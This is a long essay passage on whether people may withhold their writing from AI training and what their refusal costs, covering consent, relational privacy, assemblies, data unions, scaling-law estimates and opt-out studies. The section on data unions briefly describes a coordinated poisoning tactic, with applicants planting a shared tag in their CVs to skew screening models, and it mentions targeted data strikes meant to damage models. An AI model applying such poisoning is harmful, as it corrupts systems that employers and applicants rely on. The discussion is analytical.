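The villagers Ostrom studied knew one another. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reported experiments in which just being able to talk to one another made people overuse a shared resource less. The people in Common Crawl's archive can't do this, because most of them don't know they are in it. Making the community national doesn't solve the problem either. Chan and colleagues would set up their data trust in a country with a lot of AI development, such as the United States or Britain. The trust would manage the posts of people in Lisbon, who can't vote for the legislature it reports to.

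Ostrom's idea of smaller groups within larger ones offers a partial answer. Mara's forum could decide what happens to its posts, a federation of patient groups could bargain for many forums at once, and national law could set limits for everybody. That might work for forums with active members, but much of the web is abandoned blogs and sites whose owners nobody can find. A public body might have to make the rules for those.

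Mara also never gave her posts to the whole world, even though strangers could read them. If she had used a private group instead, relatives who were too embarrassed or too tired to apply for membership would never have found the advice.

The forum looks more like a commons than the web does. Its members write for each other, and moderators remove abusive posts and may warn people before banning them. On this view, a developer that scrapes the forum resembles an outsider who grazes a herd on Törbel's pasture as if it were open to everyone. Vincent has suggested defining some kinds of content as "commons by default", with clear rules about which organisations may train on them. Encyclopedia articles and old public-domain books would be easy candidates, unlike a support group's posts.

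### What Mara would owe

Owning an extra cow didn't entitle a Törbel family to send it up to the shared pasture, because the family used the pasture, its neighbours kept to the limit, and it had a vote on that limit. If the web's users had similar rules for training data, Mara would have a similar duty to follow them. The rules might let developers train on forum posts with names and medical details removed, in return for money that kept the forums running. She could argue and vote against such a rule, but if it was fair and she lost, her dislike of the chatbot's maker wouldn't be a good enough reason to ignore it.

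As a member of a commons, she would have a duty to follow its rules. In return she would be owed a real say, along with protections for her and her father that the other members couldn't vote away. At present she has neither, and so far nobody has made a rule that she would break by withholding her posts. Some people argue that, in fairness to other users, she ought to contribute anyway because she uses the chatbot, but that argument doesn't depend on the web being a commons.

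## Who can consent when data concerns many people?

Mara can try to keep her own posts out of training, but other people hold data about her too. Suppose she has lunch with four other members of her forum, and one of them posts a photograph of the group. The other four don't mind if developers train on it, but Mara does. If everyone in the picture has to agree, Mara's refusal overrides the other four, but if the person who posted it decides, she has no say in how her image is used.

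Blurring her face would settle that dispute. A friend's post about how exhausted Mara has been since her father's diagnosis is harder, because all of it is about her. When Europeans object to Meta's AI training, the objection covers only what they post themselves. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority, says Meta can still use photos and posts about them on other people's accounts unless those people object too. According to Meta's own notice, quoted by the British online-safety charity SWGfL, this also applies to people who are only mentioned in someone else's caption, even if they have no account.

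Relatives share much of their DNA, so one person's genetic test reveals something about the whole family. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that testing companies ask only the person being tested for permission, although police now search genetic profiles for suspects' distant relatives. In 2018, police in California used relatives' DNA to identify Joseph DeAngelo, the Golden State Killer. The same method would work on anyone in a tested person's family.

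### What other people's data reveals

A company can also learn about Mara from data about people who resemble her. Suppose she and her sister both look after their father, and a researcher measures how stressed carers are. The scores are standardised to have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The sisters' scores are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. If the sister reveals that her score is $x$, Mara's score has an expected value of $\rho x$ and a remaining variance of $1-\rho^2$.

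With a correlation of 0.8, the sister's disclosure removes 64% of the variance in Mara's score, leaving 0.36, even though Mara herself has disclosed nothing. If the sister scored 2, the best guess for Mara is 1.6. Before the disclosure, a range with a 95% chance of containing Mara's score ran from about −2 to 2. Now it runs from about 0.4 to 2.8.

Strangers seldom resemble each other that closely. With a correlation of 0.3, one disclosure removes only 9% of the variance. But a company can combine many disclosures. If every pair of people in a group has a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ people's exact scores remove a share of $n\rho^2/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ of the variance in another member's score. At 0.3, ten people remove about 24% and a hundred remove about 29%, and the share never exceeds 30%. Most of the reduction comes from the early disclosures, so after the first hundred, one more person's refusal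 hardly protects anyone else.

That doesn't mean Mara's sister wronged her by talking about her own stress. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz imagine identical twins, Peter and Carl. Peter posts that he has inherited a risk of heart disease, and Carl, who had kept the same result secret, accuses Peter of violating his privacy. Munch and Mainz think sharing information about yourself could violate someone else's right to privacy only in very special cases like this one, if at all. They argue that people must be able to find out the facts that determine their duties. Peter knows he has a twin, but someone who posts a picture of his car can't know what software will one day be used to infer about other people who drive the same model.

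This seems right, but it clears only the person who shares the data. If an insurer raises Mara's premium because of her sister's score, Mara can still complain about the insurer.

### Why people sell their data cheaply

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models how these connections affect the price of data. A platform makes each of two users a take-it-or-leave-it offer of money or a free service for her data. Each user's data is a noisy measure of her trait, and in this example it removes half of the platform's uncertainty about her. If the two users' traits have a correlation of 0.8, the same data also removes 32% of the platform's uncertainty about the other user. An exact measure would remove 64%.

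If the two users were unrelated, each would lose 0.50 units of privacy by selling her data, and the platform would have to compensate her for that loss. With a correlation of 0.8 between them, one user loses 0.32 units when the other sells. Selling her own data then takes away only another 0.28 units, which is all the platform has to pay her for. She loses 0.60 units in total, more than if the two were unrelated, but receives little more than half the payment.

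Both users may then sell data that they would rather keep private. Suppose each values her privacy at twice what the information is worth to the platform. Each user loses privacy she values at 1.19 and is paid 0.55, while the platform gains information worth 0.60. The two users lose much more than the platform gains.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people who care a great deal about privacy may still give their data away because they think others have already revealed most of it. Economists often treat this willingness to share as evidence that people don't care much about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms doesn't fix the problem. The market is efficient if the people who value privacy most have data unrelated to anyone else's, but that is rarely true of families or people with the same illness.

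The paper's model fits Mara's chats better than her forum posts, because nobody offered her anything for the posts. As one remedy, the paper proposes that a trusted intermediary transform each user's data to remove its correlation with other people's data before the platform sees it. This suits language models poorly, because they learn mostly from what people's texts have in common.

### The people who never shared anything

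In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Viljoen argues that laws based on individual control overlook most of the interests at stake. In one of her examples, Adam, a former gang member, posts a picture of his gang tattoo, hoping it will help identify other members. A company trains recognition software on the picture, and police use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam agreed to all of this. Ben has much more at stake, but he has no dealings with the company, and giving Adam more control over his own data wouldn't help Ben.

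Viljoen calls Adam's relation to the company vertical and his relation to Ben horizontal. Privacy law mostly governs vertical relations, through consent forms and rights against whoever collected the data. But companies collect data largely to learn about people like Ben. A data company makes its money from the similarities between people, so it wouldn't want to get rid of them, unlike a factory, which would get rid of its smoke if that cost nothing.

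Another of Viljoen's examples is household water use, which reveals when people get up, cook and wash. A company could collect the readings to sell to advertisers and insurers, or a public water authority could collect them to share out water fairly in a drought. A rule of individual consent treats the two alike. Viljoen thinks the authority may be justified in collecting data even from households that object, provided that everyone affected has a real say in why and how it does so. If those households could opt out, the resulting bad planning might hurt the poorest and driest districts most.

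The theory works best for systems that sort people, such as those that police, lenders and insurers use. It gives weaker grounds for objecting to a chatbot that learned from carers' posts how to explain evening confusion, since nobody is treated worse for resembling the people in those posts. Ben's interest also doesn't cancel Adam's. If Adam had refused to share his picture, he could still complain that the company took it. But Ben's case shows that even consent from everyone in a dataset wouldn't justify every use of it.

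### An assembly chosen by lot

If individuals can't settle these questions separately, perhaps a group could settle them on everyone's behalf. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose "consent assemblies", modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland held on abortion and same-sex marriage. An assembly would work as follows:

1. A regulator, or a company that wants data, submits a written request explaining the planned use, the reasons for it and its possible effects. A neutral body, such as a data protection authority, runs the assembly.
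2. Organisers invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. From those who volunteer, they draw 30 to 200 by lot, adjusting the draw to match the population in age, gender and similar respects, and perhaps in attitudes to privacy.
3. Members question companies, lawyers, engineers and privacy groups. This may take a day or a few months.
4. They discuss the request in small groups and all together, with a facilitator. Ideally, they can also negotiate terms with the companies.
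5. They accept the request, accept it with conditions or reject it. Organisers pass on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support.
6. If the technology or the law changes, a new group of members considers the question again.

In an imagined example, a start-up offers to pay several platforms for pictures that users uploaded before generative AI existed. The data protection authority invites people who have uploaded pictures to an assembly, along with people who haven't, since bystanders appear in the pictures too. It also holds a separate assembly for women and racialised people. The assembly rejects the request because users couldn't have foreseen this use. The example illustrates how an assembly might work, but it isn't evidence of what a real one would decide.

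The 75% threshold is less demanding than it sounds. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of real assemblies in which three-quarters of the proposed policies had more than 90% support. But an assembly that splits 60 to 40 still needs a rule. If companies could go ahead whenever an assembly made no recommendation, 60% opposition would have no effect. Treating a split as a refusal seems safer, since the companies are the ones asking for permission.

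A small assembly can also miss people with unusual concerns. If one person in a hundred cares for a parent with dementia, a purely random group of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. Holding separate assemblies for particular groups would help, but someone would have to decide which groups get one.

Mara might also object that the assembly isn't giving consent. She never appointed its members, and they can no more waive her claims than survey respondents can. Her objection seems correct. The assembly is better understood as a small parliament that makes rules, and careful discussion may make those rules better and fairer. Whether they bind Mara depends on what any majority has the right to decide about her data.

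### Trusts and unions

Mara could choose a representative herself. In a data trust, people pool their data or their rights over it, and an independent trustee negotiates with companies. The trustee has a legal duty to act in the members' interests, as a pension fund's trustees do. If Mara's forum set one up, a developer would have a single body to ask, and members could leave if they disliked its decisions. The national trust that Chan and colleagues propose would instead scrape people's posts whether or not they had joined.

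The trust can claim its members' consent because they choose to join. Viljoen objects that trusts like this often represent only the people who supply the data and ignore the people it will be used on. Mara's trustee would owe a duty to Mara but perhaps none to her father. A developer that disliked the trustee's terms could also learn much the same things from another carers' forum.

A data union would bargain like a trade union and call on its members to withhold data together if talks failed. In the example from *Too Much Data*, the two users sell for 0.55 each only because each expects the other to sell. If they agreed to refuse, neither would want to break the agreement at that price, since a lone seller would give up privacy worth 1.00 to her. The platform couldn't profitably buy from only one of them, because it would have to pay 1.00 for information worth 0.82.

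An agreement among two million people would be much harder to maintain. In the model, people who value their privacy less than the platform values their information always sell, and their data reveals a lot about everyone else. Strikers also need something to withhold. When Hollywood's actors and writers struck in 2023, partly over AI, they withheld work the studios needed. Members of Mara's forum have less to withhold, since developers may already have their old posts.

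Members could instead change their data together. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of job applicants who all put the same formatting tag in their CVs, so that screening software learns to associate the tag with a skill employers want. The tactic has less effect if the developer uses differential privacy. This training method caps each record's influence on the model and adds random noise, which also weakens the applicants' shared signal. A safeguard for individuals can therefore leave a group with less bargaining power. That isn't always a loss, since applicants who lack the skill could use the tag too.

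### Indigenous data sovereignty

Some groups already have institutions that can decide for them. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their members, lands and cultures. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of the data.
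- **Authority to control:** they should govern it through their own institutions.
- **Responsibility:** people who use the data should show how they are supporting Indigenous self-determination.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

The experience of the Havasupai, who live in and around the Grand Canyon, shows why consent forms may not be enough. From 1990, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members who were worried about the tribe's high rates of diabetes and who signed broadly worded forms. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the samples.

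Findings about inbreeding affected every Havasupai, including those who had not given blood. A tribal review board could have asked about later uses and refused them on behalf of the whole tribe. The Navajo Nation went further in 2002 and stopped all genetic research on its land.

The same approach can govern training data. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018 and used it to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It shares the recordings only for uses that benefit Māori, whereas anyone may use the recordings in Common Voice. Artists who object to AI training have also borrowed a slogan from Indigenous campaigners. In their earlier paper on creative workers, Kyi and colleagues trace "consent, credit, and compensation" to a 2017 campaign to protect Indigenous cultural property.

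Mara's forum can't simply adopt the CARE principles. An Indigenous nation has its own government and often a long history of outsiders taking its land and knowledge, while the forum has a volunteer administrator and members who may leave next month. Still, the forum's members too could reasonably object to a study that portrayed relatives of people with dementia as neglectful, even if it named no one.

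### What may a majority decide?

Suppose an assembly votes 80 to 20 to let developers train on forum posts, and Mara would have voted against it. Kyi and colleagues compare assemblies to elected governments, whose decisions also bind people who disagree.

Someone who votes against a new hospital, for example, still has to pay the taxes that help fund it. Robert Nozick compared taxes on earnings to forced labour, and a few other philosophers also think this is wrong, but most people accept it. The taxpayer loses only money, everyone pays under the same rules, and the hospital might never open if people could choose not to pay.

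By contrast, no vote can put an unwilling adult into a drug trial, even one that might save more lives than the hospital. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, lets researchers consult family members or community leaders where appropriate. But even with the community's approval, they can't enrol a person who is able to consent and hasn't freely agreed. The community's objection can still give researchers a reason to stay away.

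Whether a person's refusal may be overridden depends more on how serious and reversible the loss is, and on whether the purpose requires people who object, than on whether it involves money or the body. Police can make a suspected drunk driver give a blood sample, for example. The loss of a secret is permanent, unlike a tax, which a government can refund. A drug trial doesn't need people who object, because it can usually find volunteers.

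A majority may be able to require people's data for one purpose without being free to use it for others. In 1983, after widespread protests against a census, West Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination". It still held that the state could make people answer questions for statistics, since a census with many gaps would be of little use. But it struck down rules that let officials use the answers to correct local population registers.

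General facts about language, such as what "sundowning" means, are closer to taxes, because no single writer has a claim over them. A face, a voice, a genome or a name attached to a diagnosis is closer to the drug trial, because exposure can be serious and permanent. Mara's posts with the names removed fall in between, because a neighbour might still recognise the man in slippers.

The purpose matters even when sharing data is like paying a tax. A vote to give the water authority household readings wouldn't entitle it to sell them to insurers, and commercial training seems closer to that sale unless the public gets something definite in return. The authority may also need readings from nearly every household, while a developer can train a good model without Mara's posts. A majority therefore has less reason to override her refusal than a taxpayer's.

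### Should a dissenter keep a veto?

Kyi and colleagues would let individuals opt out of an assembly's decision. This answers much of Mara's objection, but it creates an opt-out rule, with the usual weaknesses. A better rule would depend on the data. For names, faces and medical details, an assembly's approval would cover only people who had also agreed themselves. For ordinary posts with identifying details removed, it would cover everyone who hadn't objected. Objecting should be easy and require no explanation. HmbBfDI said in 2025 that giving reasons was optional on Meta's form.

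If the assembly said no, developers would have to leave out everyone's posts, but a member could still offer her own. Otherwise the majority would be silencing her. She would have to remove what she had written about other people or ask them first. A tribe may have good reason to go further and forbid research on even willing members' DNA, because one member's sample reveals so much about the rest.

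Mara's veto should cover data that identifies her, including her friend's post and her face in the lunch photograph. It can't reasonably cover everything that others' data reveals about her, because she could then stop her sister from discussing the sister's own stress. Viljoen makes a similar distinction: individuals keep rights over their unique biometric identifiers and against being singled out from data about a population. Laws that restrict what companies may do with inferences can cover much of the rest. Since 2008, for example, US law has barred health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information, including relatives' test results.

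If Mara's father can no longer decide for himself, someone would also have to use the veto for him. Mara is the obvious person, but she published his story. She would have to ask what he would have wanted before he became ill, even if the answer meant taking down posts that had helped other families.

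## How much does one refusal, or many, change a model?

Suppose a developer agrees to leave Mara's posts out of its next model. Her father's story would be safer. Other users of the chatbot would lose almost nothing if her posts are much like everyone else's, though they might lose something useful if hers are unusual.

### One person's share

While a language model trains, developers track its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of $p$, the loss on that token is $-\ln p$, and the overall loss is the average over many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

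$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure what a writer will say next. Only the last term depends on the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $B$ at 410.7 and $\beta$ at 0.28.

Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, which is within the usual range of 200 billion to 20 trillion that *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives. The data term is then about 0.084. Now take out one person's million tokens. That is roughly a thousand words a day for two years, far more than Mara ever posted. The loss rises by about

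$$0.28 \times 0.084 \times \frac{10^{6}}{1.5 \times 10^{13}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-9}$$

or 1.6 billionths. Removing half of all the data would multiply the term by $2^{0.28}$, or about 1.21, and so raise the loss by about 0.018.

If the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 15%, losing half the data would lower that to about 14.7%. Losing one person's million tokens would lower it to about 14.99999998%. Retraining the model on the same texts in a different order would change the probability far more than losing that person's tokens would.

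The formula is a rough guide at this scale, since Hoffmann and colleagues used at most 500 billion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed their data and found that the published numbers fit it poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts poorly for training runs much larger than those it was fitted to. Using the estimates in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) instead would roughly halve both results, to 0.8 billionths and 0.009. But the first result would have to be too low by a factor of about a million for anyone to notice one average person's absence.

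A more serious problem is the word "average". The formula counts tokens and assumes that they are all equally useful.

### Where the average misleads

One refusal can do a lot for a person's privacy with practically no effect on the model's general quality. If someone's phone number appears on only one web page, and the developer leaves that page out of the training data, the model can't memorise the number.

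One person's text also matters more where there is little other text. If a language has only ten million tokens online, someone who wrote a million of them supplied a tenth of what a model could learn from. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a Swiss model trained on text in 1,811 languages. The amount of text fell so quickly from one language to the next that they filtered for quality only in the 20 languages with the most.

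Illnesses vary in the same way. Thousands of people have described the evening confusion of ordinary dementia, so losing Mara's description would make little difference to a model. If only three families have written about a rare inherited form, each refusal removes about a third of the first-hand accounts. Perhaps one nurse has written the only good page on how to bathe a patient who has become afraid of water. The formula would give her few hundred tokens the same value as an advert of equal length.

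Nobody can say exactly how much Mara's posts contribute. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) write in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that tracing a model's output back to particular training texts is still largely unsolved. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that the value of data to a developer also depends on what other data it has. Mara's posts would matter more to a developer that had no data from other carers' forums.

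If people want their refusal to hurt a company, a small, well-chosen group could do more damage than a larger group chosen at random. *Data Leverage* (2020) suggests that organisers of a "data strike", in which many people withhold data together, could target one kind of content, such as a single film genre on a recommendation site. They could also recruit the heaviest users, whose data has disproportionate influence. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) analyses the worst case, in which people choose their deletion requests to damage the model as much as possible.

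### What opt-outs have cost so far

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a model loses when its developers respect opt-outs. They trained two small models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For the second model, they first removed the sites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025, even if Common Crawl had copied the pages years earlier. This removed 8% of the tokens. Both models still trained on 100 billion tokens, so the comparison excludes any effect of having less text.

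On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the refused sites averaged 42.8%, and the model trained with them averaged 42.5%. That lead comes from a single test. On the other nine, the model without the refused sites was about 0.3 points behind. Models this small also score close to chance on several of the tests, which could hide a real difference.

Fan and colleagues then also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens. The average changed only slightly, to 42.6%. One reason is that other sites republish the news. After the opt-outs, 0.27% of the remaining documents still shared a run of 50 tokens with the *New York Times*, compared with 0.35% before. If relatives had copied Mara's posts onto other sites, blocking crawlers from her forum would have left those copies in the data.

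Some specialised knowledge did suffer. The model without the refused sites was worse at facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to fool it. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues further trained a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens, adding back major medical sites that had opted out. It scored 63.0% on questions about biomedical research, compared with 61.4% after the same further training without those sites. On a set of health and science claims, it scored 46.9%, compared with 44.5%. Some of this may be noise, since adding back mathematics and science sites instead raised the score on those claims by 1.1 points. The medical sites made no clear difference to a model that had trained for much less time.

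Results were similar on a specialised task. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compared a model fine-tuned on 2,657 research articles with one fine-tuned only on the 1,431 that had permissive licences. Removing nearly half the articles lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 2.1.

So opt-outs had barely weakened small models by early 2025, except perhaps in fields such as medicine. Fan and colleagues suspect that data from many small publishers was making up for the data lost when large ones opted out. If so, performance could drop quickly once the small publishers opt out too. The team couldn't afford to test larger models, which might lose more because they have more capacity to learn rare facts.

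### Models built on permitted data

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) set a much stricter rule in *The Common Pile v0.1*, using only text that was in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. They collected eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, parliamentary debates, old books and computer code. They used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

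The shorter training run produced a model that beat others of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, such as Meta's first Llama model, on more than half of the tests. The longer run produced a model that roughly matched Llama 2, although Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens. Both models were well behind Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens.

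The comparison with Qwen3 isn't a fair test of the text's quality, but the licence rule partly explains the difference in quantity. Common Corpus, another large collection of permitted text, also has only about 2 trillion tokens. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, training on 2 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion raises the loss by about 0.08, more than four times the effect of halving the data in the earlier example. Leaving out people who object therefore harms a model far less than leaving out everyone who hasn't given permission.

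Later models trained on Common Pile text have been small. *Anchored Decoding* (February 2026) introduced TinyComma, which has 1.8 billion parameters, and reports that TinyComma was the best open model of its size in its makers' tests. *Mimir* (2026), which also has fewer than 2 billion parameters, was trained partly on exercises that its makers derived from the Common Pile.

As with Wikipedia's licence, none of this is consent from the people a text describes, such as those named in court decisions. Kandpal and colleagues did replace email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders.

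The developers of Apertus, the Swiss model, respected opt-outs but didn't require open licences for all its web text. They applied robots.txt files from January 2025 to pages collected since 2013, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. They kept pages from sites whose robots.txt files they couldn't retrieve. They may also have missed refusals expressed in other ways, since *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) reports that no available tool reliably finds every machine-readable opt-out.

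Hernández-Cano and colleagues also tried to prevent memorisation. They left about 2% of tokens out of what the model was trained to predict, so it was never trained to reproduce a whole passage. They report that this strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times. This method would reduce the risk to Mara if a developer trained on her posts anyway, but the model could still learn a fact about her father and state it in other words.

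Apertus 1.5 followed in October 2026 and can also interpret images and sound. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the size of one collection of web pages with images depended heavily on how they treated sites whose preference was unknown. Excluding the sites known to refuse removed about 2% of the collection, while accepting only sites on their existing list of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%.

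They compared Apertus 1.5 with fully open models, whose makers also publish their data and training methods, and with open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters but usually not the data. These are some of the scores, in percent, without the step-by-step reasoning that some of the models can do before answering:

| Model and parameters | Type | General knowledge | Following instructions | Mathematics |
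|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | Fully open | 70.5 | 87.1 | 41.2 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | Fully open | 67.1 | 82.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Open-weight | 83.7 | 84.3 | 71.4 |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | Fully open | 76.5 | 87.8 | 52.9 |
| K2-V2, 70 billion | Fully open | 88.1 | 31.1 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | Open-weight | 90.5 | 90.9 | 78.7 |

The smaller Apertus performs about as well as other fully open models, except in mathematics, but the larger one is clearly behind the best open-weight models. Opt-outs alone can't explain the gap, because the developers also excluded restrictively licensed material and gave the larger model half the additional training they had planned, to save computing power for their next project. Nobody has trained a second Apertus with the refused sites included, so the effect of refusal on performance at this size is unknown. Still,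 these results weaken a developer's claim that a useful model needs everyone's data, which matters for the legal test of necessity.

### Who refuses

Some kinds of site opt out more than others. After Fan and colleagues removed the sites that had opted out, news and science made up a smaller share of the text and personal blogs a larger one. The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, contains few blogs because people rarely put an open licence on them. Models trained on it do poorly on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and Kandpal and colleagues suggest that too little writing about hobbies, sports and personal life may be the reason.

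Suppose 1,000 relatives have written about care homes, 800 about good experiences and 200 about bad ones. People with bad experiences have more reason to fear being identified, so 60% of them refuse training, compared with 10% of the others. The developer keeps 720 good reports and 80 bad ones. The share of bad reports falls from 20% to 10%, and a model trained on them would make care homes sound better than the relatives found them. Collecting ten times as many reports wouldn't correct this if people kept refusing at the same rates. If the same number of people had refused at random, the share would have stayed at about 20%.

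People can also refuse out of self-interest. *I Prefer not to Say* (2022) includes experiments in which people disclose an optional personal detail only if it improves the decision a model makes about them. It is then unreliable to generalize from the people who disclose to those who don't.

If members of a group refuse more often than others, the model will usually be trained on less information about that group and work less well for it. This may hurt members who would gladly have contributed and others who never knew they had a choice. A daughter whose father is being neglected might get false reassurance from a chatbot because other daughters in her position kept their stories private.

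Sometimes the people who refuse would welcome this result, because police software that has learned little about a group is worse at picking out its members. But the developer of a chatbot that gives advice has good reason to look for the people missing from its data and ask them to contribute, perhaps anonymously or for payment. This can correct some of the bias without overriding anyone's refusal.

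### When one act makes no difference

Mara's own refusal makes the model practically no worse for any other user. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters, because many acts that have no noticeable effect alone have a large effect together.

In 1984 Derek Parfit imagined a large number of wounded men lying thirsty in a desert. Say there are a thousand of them, and a thousand other people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. If everyone kept their water for that reason, the men would get nothing. Parfit concluded that people should also consider what they do together, and that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

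On that view, Mara should consider the combined effect of everyone's refusals. So far they have done little measurable damage to general-purpose models, so she isn't contributing to a serious collective harm. That could change if half of all writers refused, or if most of the people who write about one illness did.

Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that acts like these usually make a difference in expectation. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 chickens, so each customer causes one chicken to be ordered on average. A chatbot has similar thresholds because it must output one token or another. A tiny change in its probabilities nearly always leaves an answer unchanged, but occasionally changes a word.

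An effect too small for any user to notice can still add up across a billion users. If losing half its training data spoiled 1% of a chatbot's answers, and the damage were proportional to the rise in loss, removing one person's million tokens would spoil about 9 answers in every 10 billion. If a billion people each asked ten questions a day, that would be about nine spoiled answers a day. The 1% figure is invented, and Mara has posted far less than a million tokens.

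Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan that there needn't always be a threshold, since sometimes no single act makes things noticeably worse. She later argued that a person can help bring about a good result without making a difference to it, as long as the result might really fail because too few people act. By that standard, a speaker of a small language may help by contributing her writing, because a model could easily end up with too little text in that language. Mara's explanation of "sundowning" hardly helps, because there are plenty of others.

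Other users lose exactly as much when Mara refuses as they would gain if she contributed, so a critic who admits that her posts would help almost no one can't also say that her refusal does much harm. Fairness might still require her to contribute, but that would need a different argument. Because one person's posts change a model so little, Mara can't expect her refusal alone to put any pressure on the company.

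Her privacy argument also relies on an unlikely harm, since the model probably wouldn't repeat her father's story even if trained on it. She can reply that the harm would be serious and would fall on someone who never agreed to the risk, while a slightly worse answer usually does little damage. That seems a good reason to give his privacy more weight, but she can't dismiss the worse answers just because they are rare.

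## Does using AI models create a duty to contribute data?

Mara costs other users almost nothing by withholding her posts. But a passenger who rides a tram without a ticket costs the other passengers almost nothing either, and most people think she should pay. A critic can say the same about Mara, who relies on other people's writing every time she opens the chatbot. The charge of free riding goes roughly like this:

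1. A chatbot is the joint product of everyone whose data trained it.
2. Mara willingly accepts its benefits.
3. The other people bore a cost in producing it.
4. Someone who accepts the benefits of a joint effort should, in fairness, do her share.
5. Mara's share is to let developers train on her data.
6. So she should let them.

Mara can't deny that she accepts the benefits, since nobody makes her open the chatbot. The other premises are less secure.

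### The principle of fairness

The principle behind the charge of free riding comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In 1955 he argued that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their freedom, those who have obeyed the rules have "a right to a similar submission" from others who benefited. If nine farmers take turns repairing a ditch, a tenth farmer whose fields it waters should take a turn too. Free riding can be wrong even when it harms nobody. The usual explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, is that the free rider claims a privilege while relying on everyone else not to claim it.

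In 1971 the American philosopher John Rawls proposed a principle of fairness, which requires people to do their part in an institution only if it is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. A 1974 example from Robert Nozick shows why acceptance might matter. Your neighbours set up a public address system, and each of them spends one day a year entertaining the neighbourhood. You have enjoyed listening to the 364 others, and now it is your turn. Nozick thinks you still needn't give up a day, because people can't put you in debt by giving you things you never asked for.

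Philosophers who defend the principle have several replies. According to *Acceptance, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, Simmons holds that people can accept even a benefit they can't avoid, if they take it "willingly and knowingly". Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, objects that Nozick's example involves a benefit of little value. Everyone needs some goods, such as physical security, for an acceptable life. Klosko thinks people owe a fair share of the cost of these goods even if they didn't ask for them, as long as the benefit is worth the cost.

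Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, agrees that if elves repair your shoes overnight and leave a bill, you needn't pay it. But he also imagines a lake where pollution from the boats is hurting the catch. Every fisherman agrees to stop polluting and help pay for the clean-up, except one, who says he never asked for cleaner water. Cullity thinks this man is being unfair. He distinguishes the two cases by what would happen if people treated all similar demands as binding. If everyone had to pay for unrequested services, trade would become chaotic and nearly everybody would be worse off, whereas everyone gains if people who share a lake have to help keep it clean.

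These disagreements matter more for Mara's father than for her. If his bank uses a model to answer his letters, he receives a benefit he never chose, and it is hardly a necessity. But Mara seeks the benefit out. Even Klosko, who allows debts for unrequested goods, says that when people can be kept from a good, such as water from a well their neighbours dug, they owe a share only if they choose to take some, as Mara does.

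### Did the others cooperate?

Hart's principle protects people who restrict their own freedom under shared rules. Most people whose posts are in the training data didn't do this. They posted for their own reasons, and developers later copied the posts without asking. A chatbot is their joint product in the sense that it wouldn't exist without their writing, but they never entered a joint enterprise. Rawls's 1964 definition, which Simmons quotes in *The Principle of Fair Play*, also assumes that the benefits depend on everyone or nearly everyone cooperating, but developers can train good models without the people who refuse.

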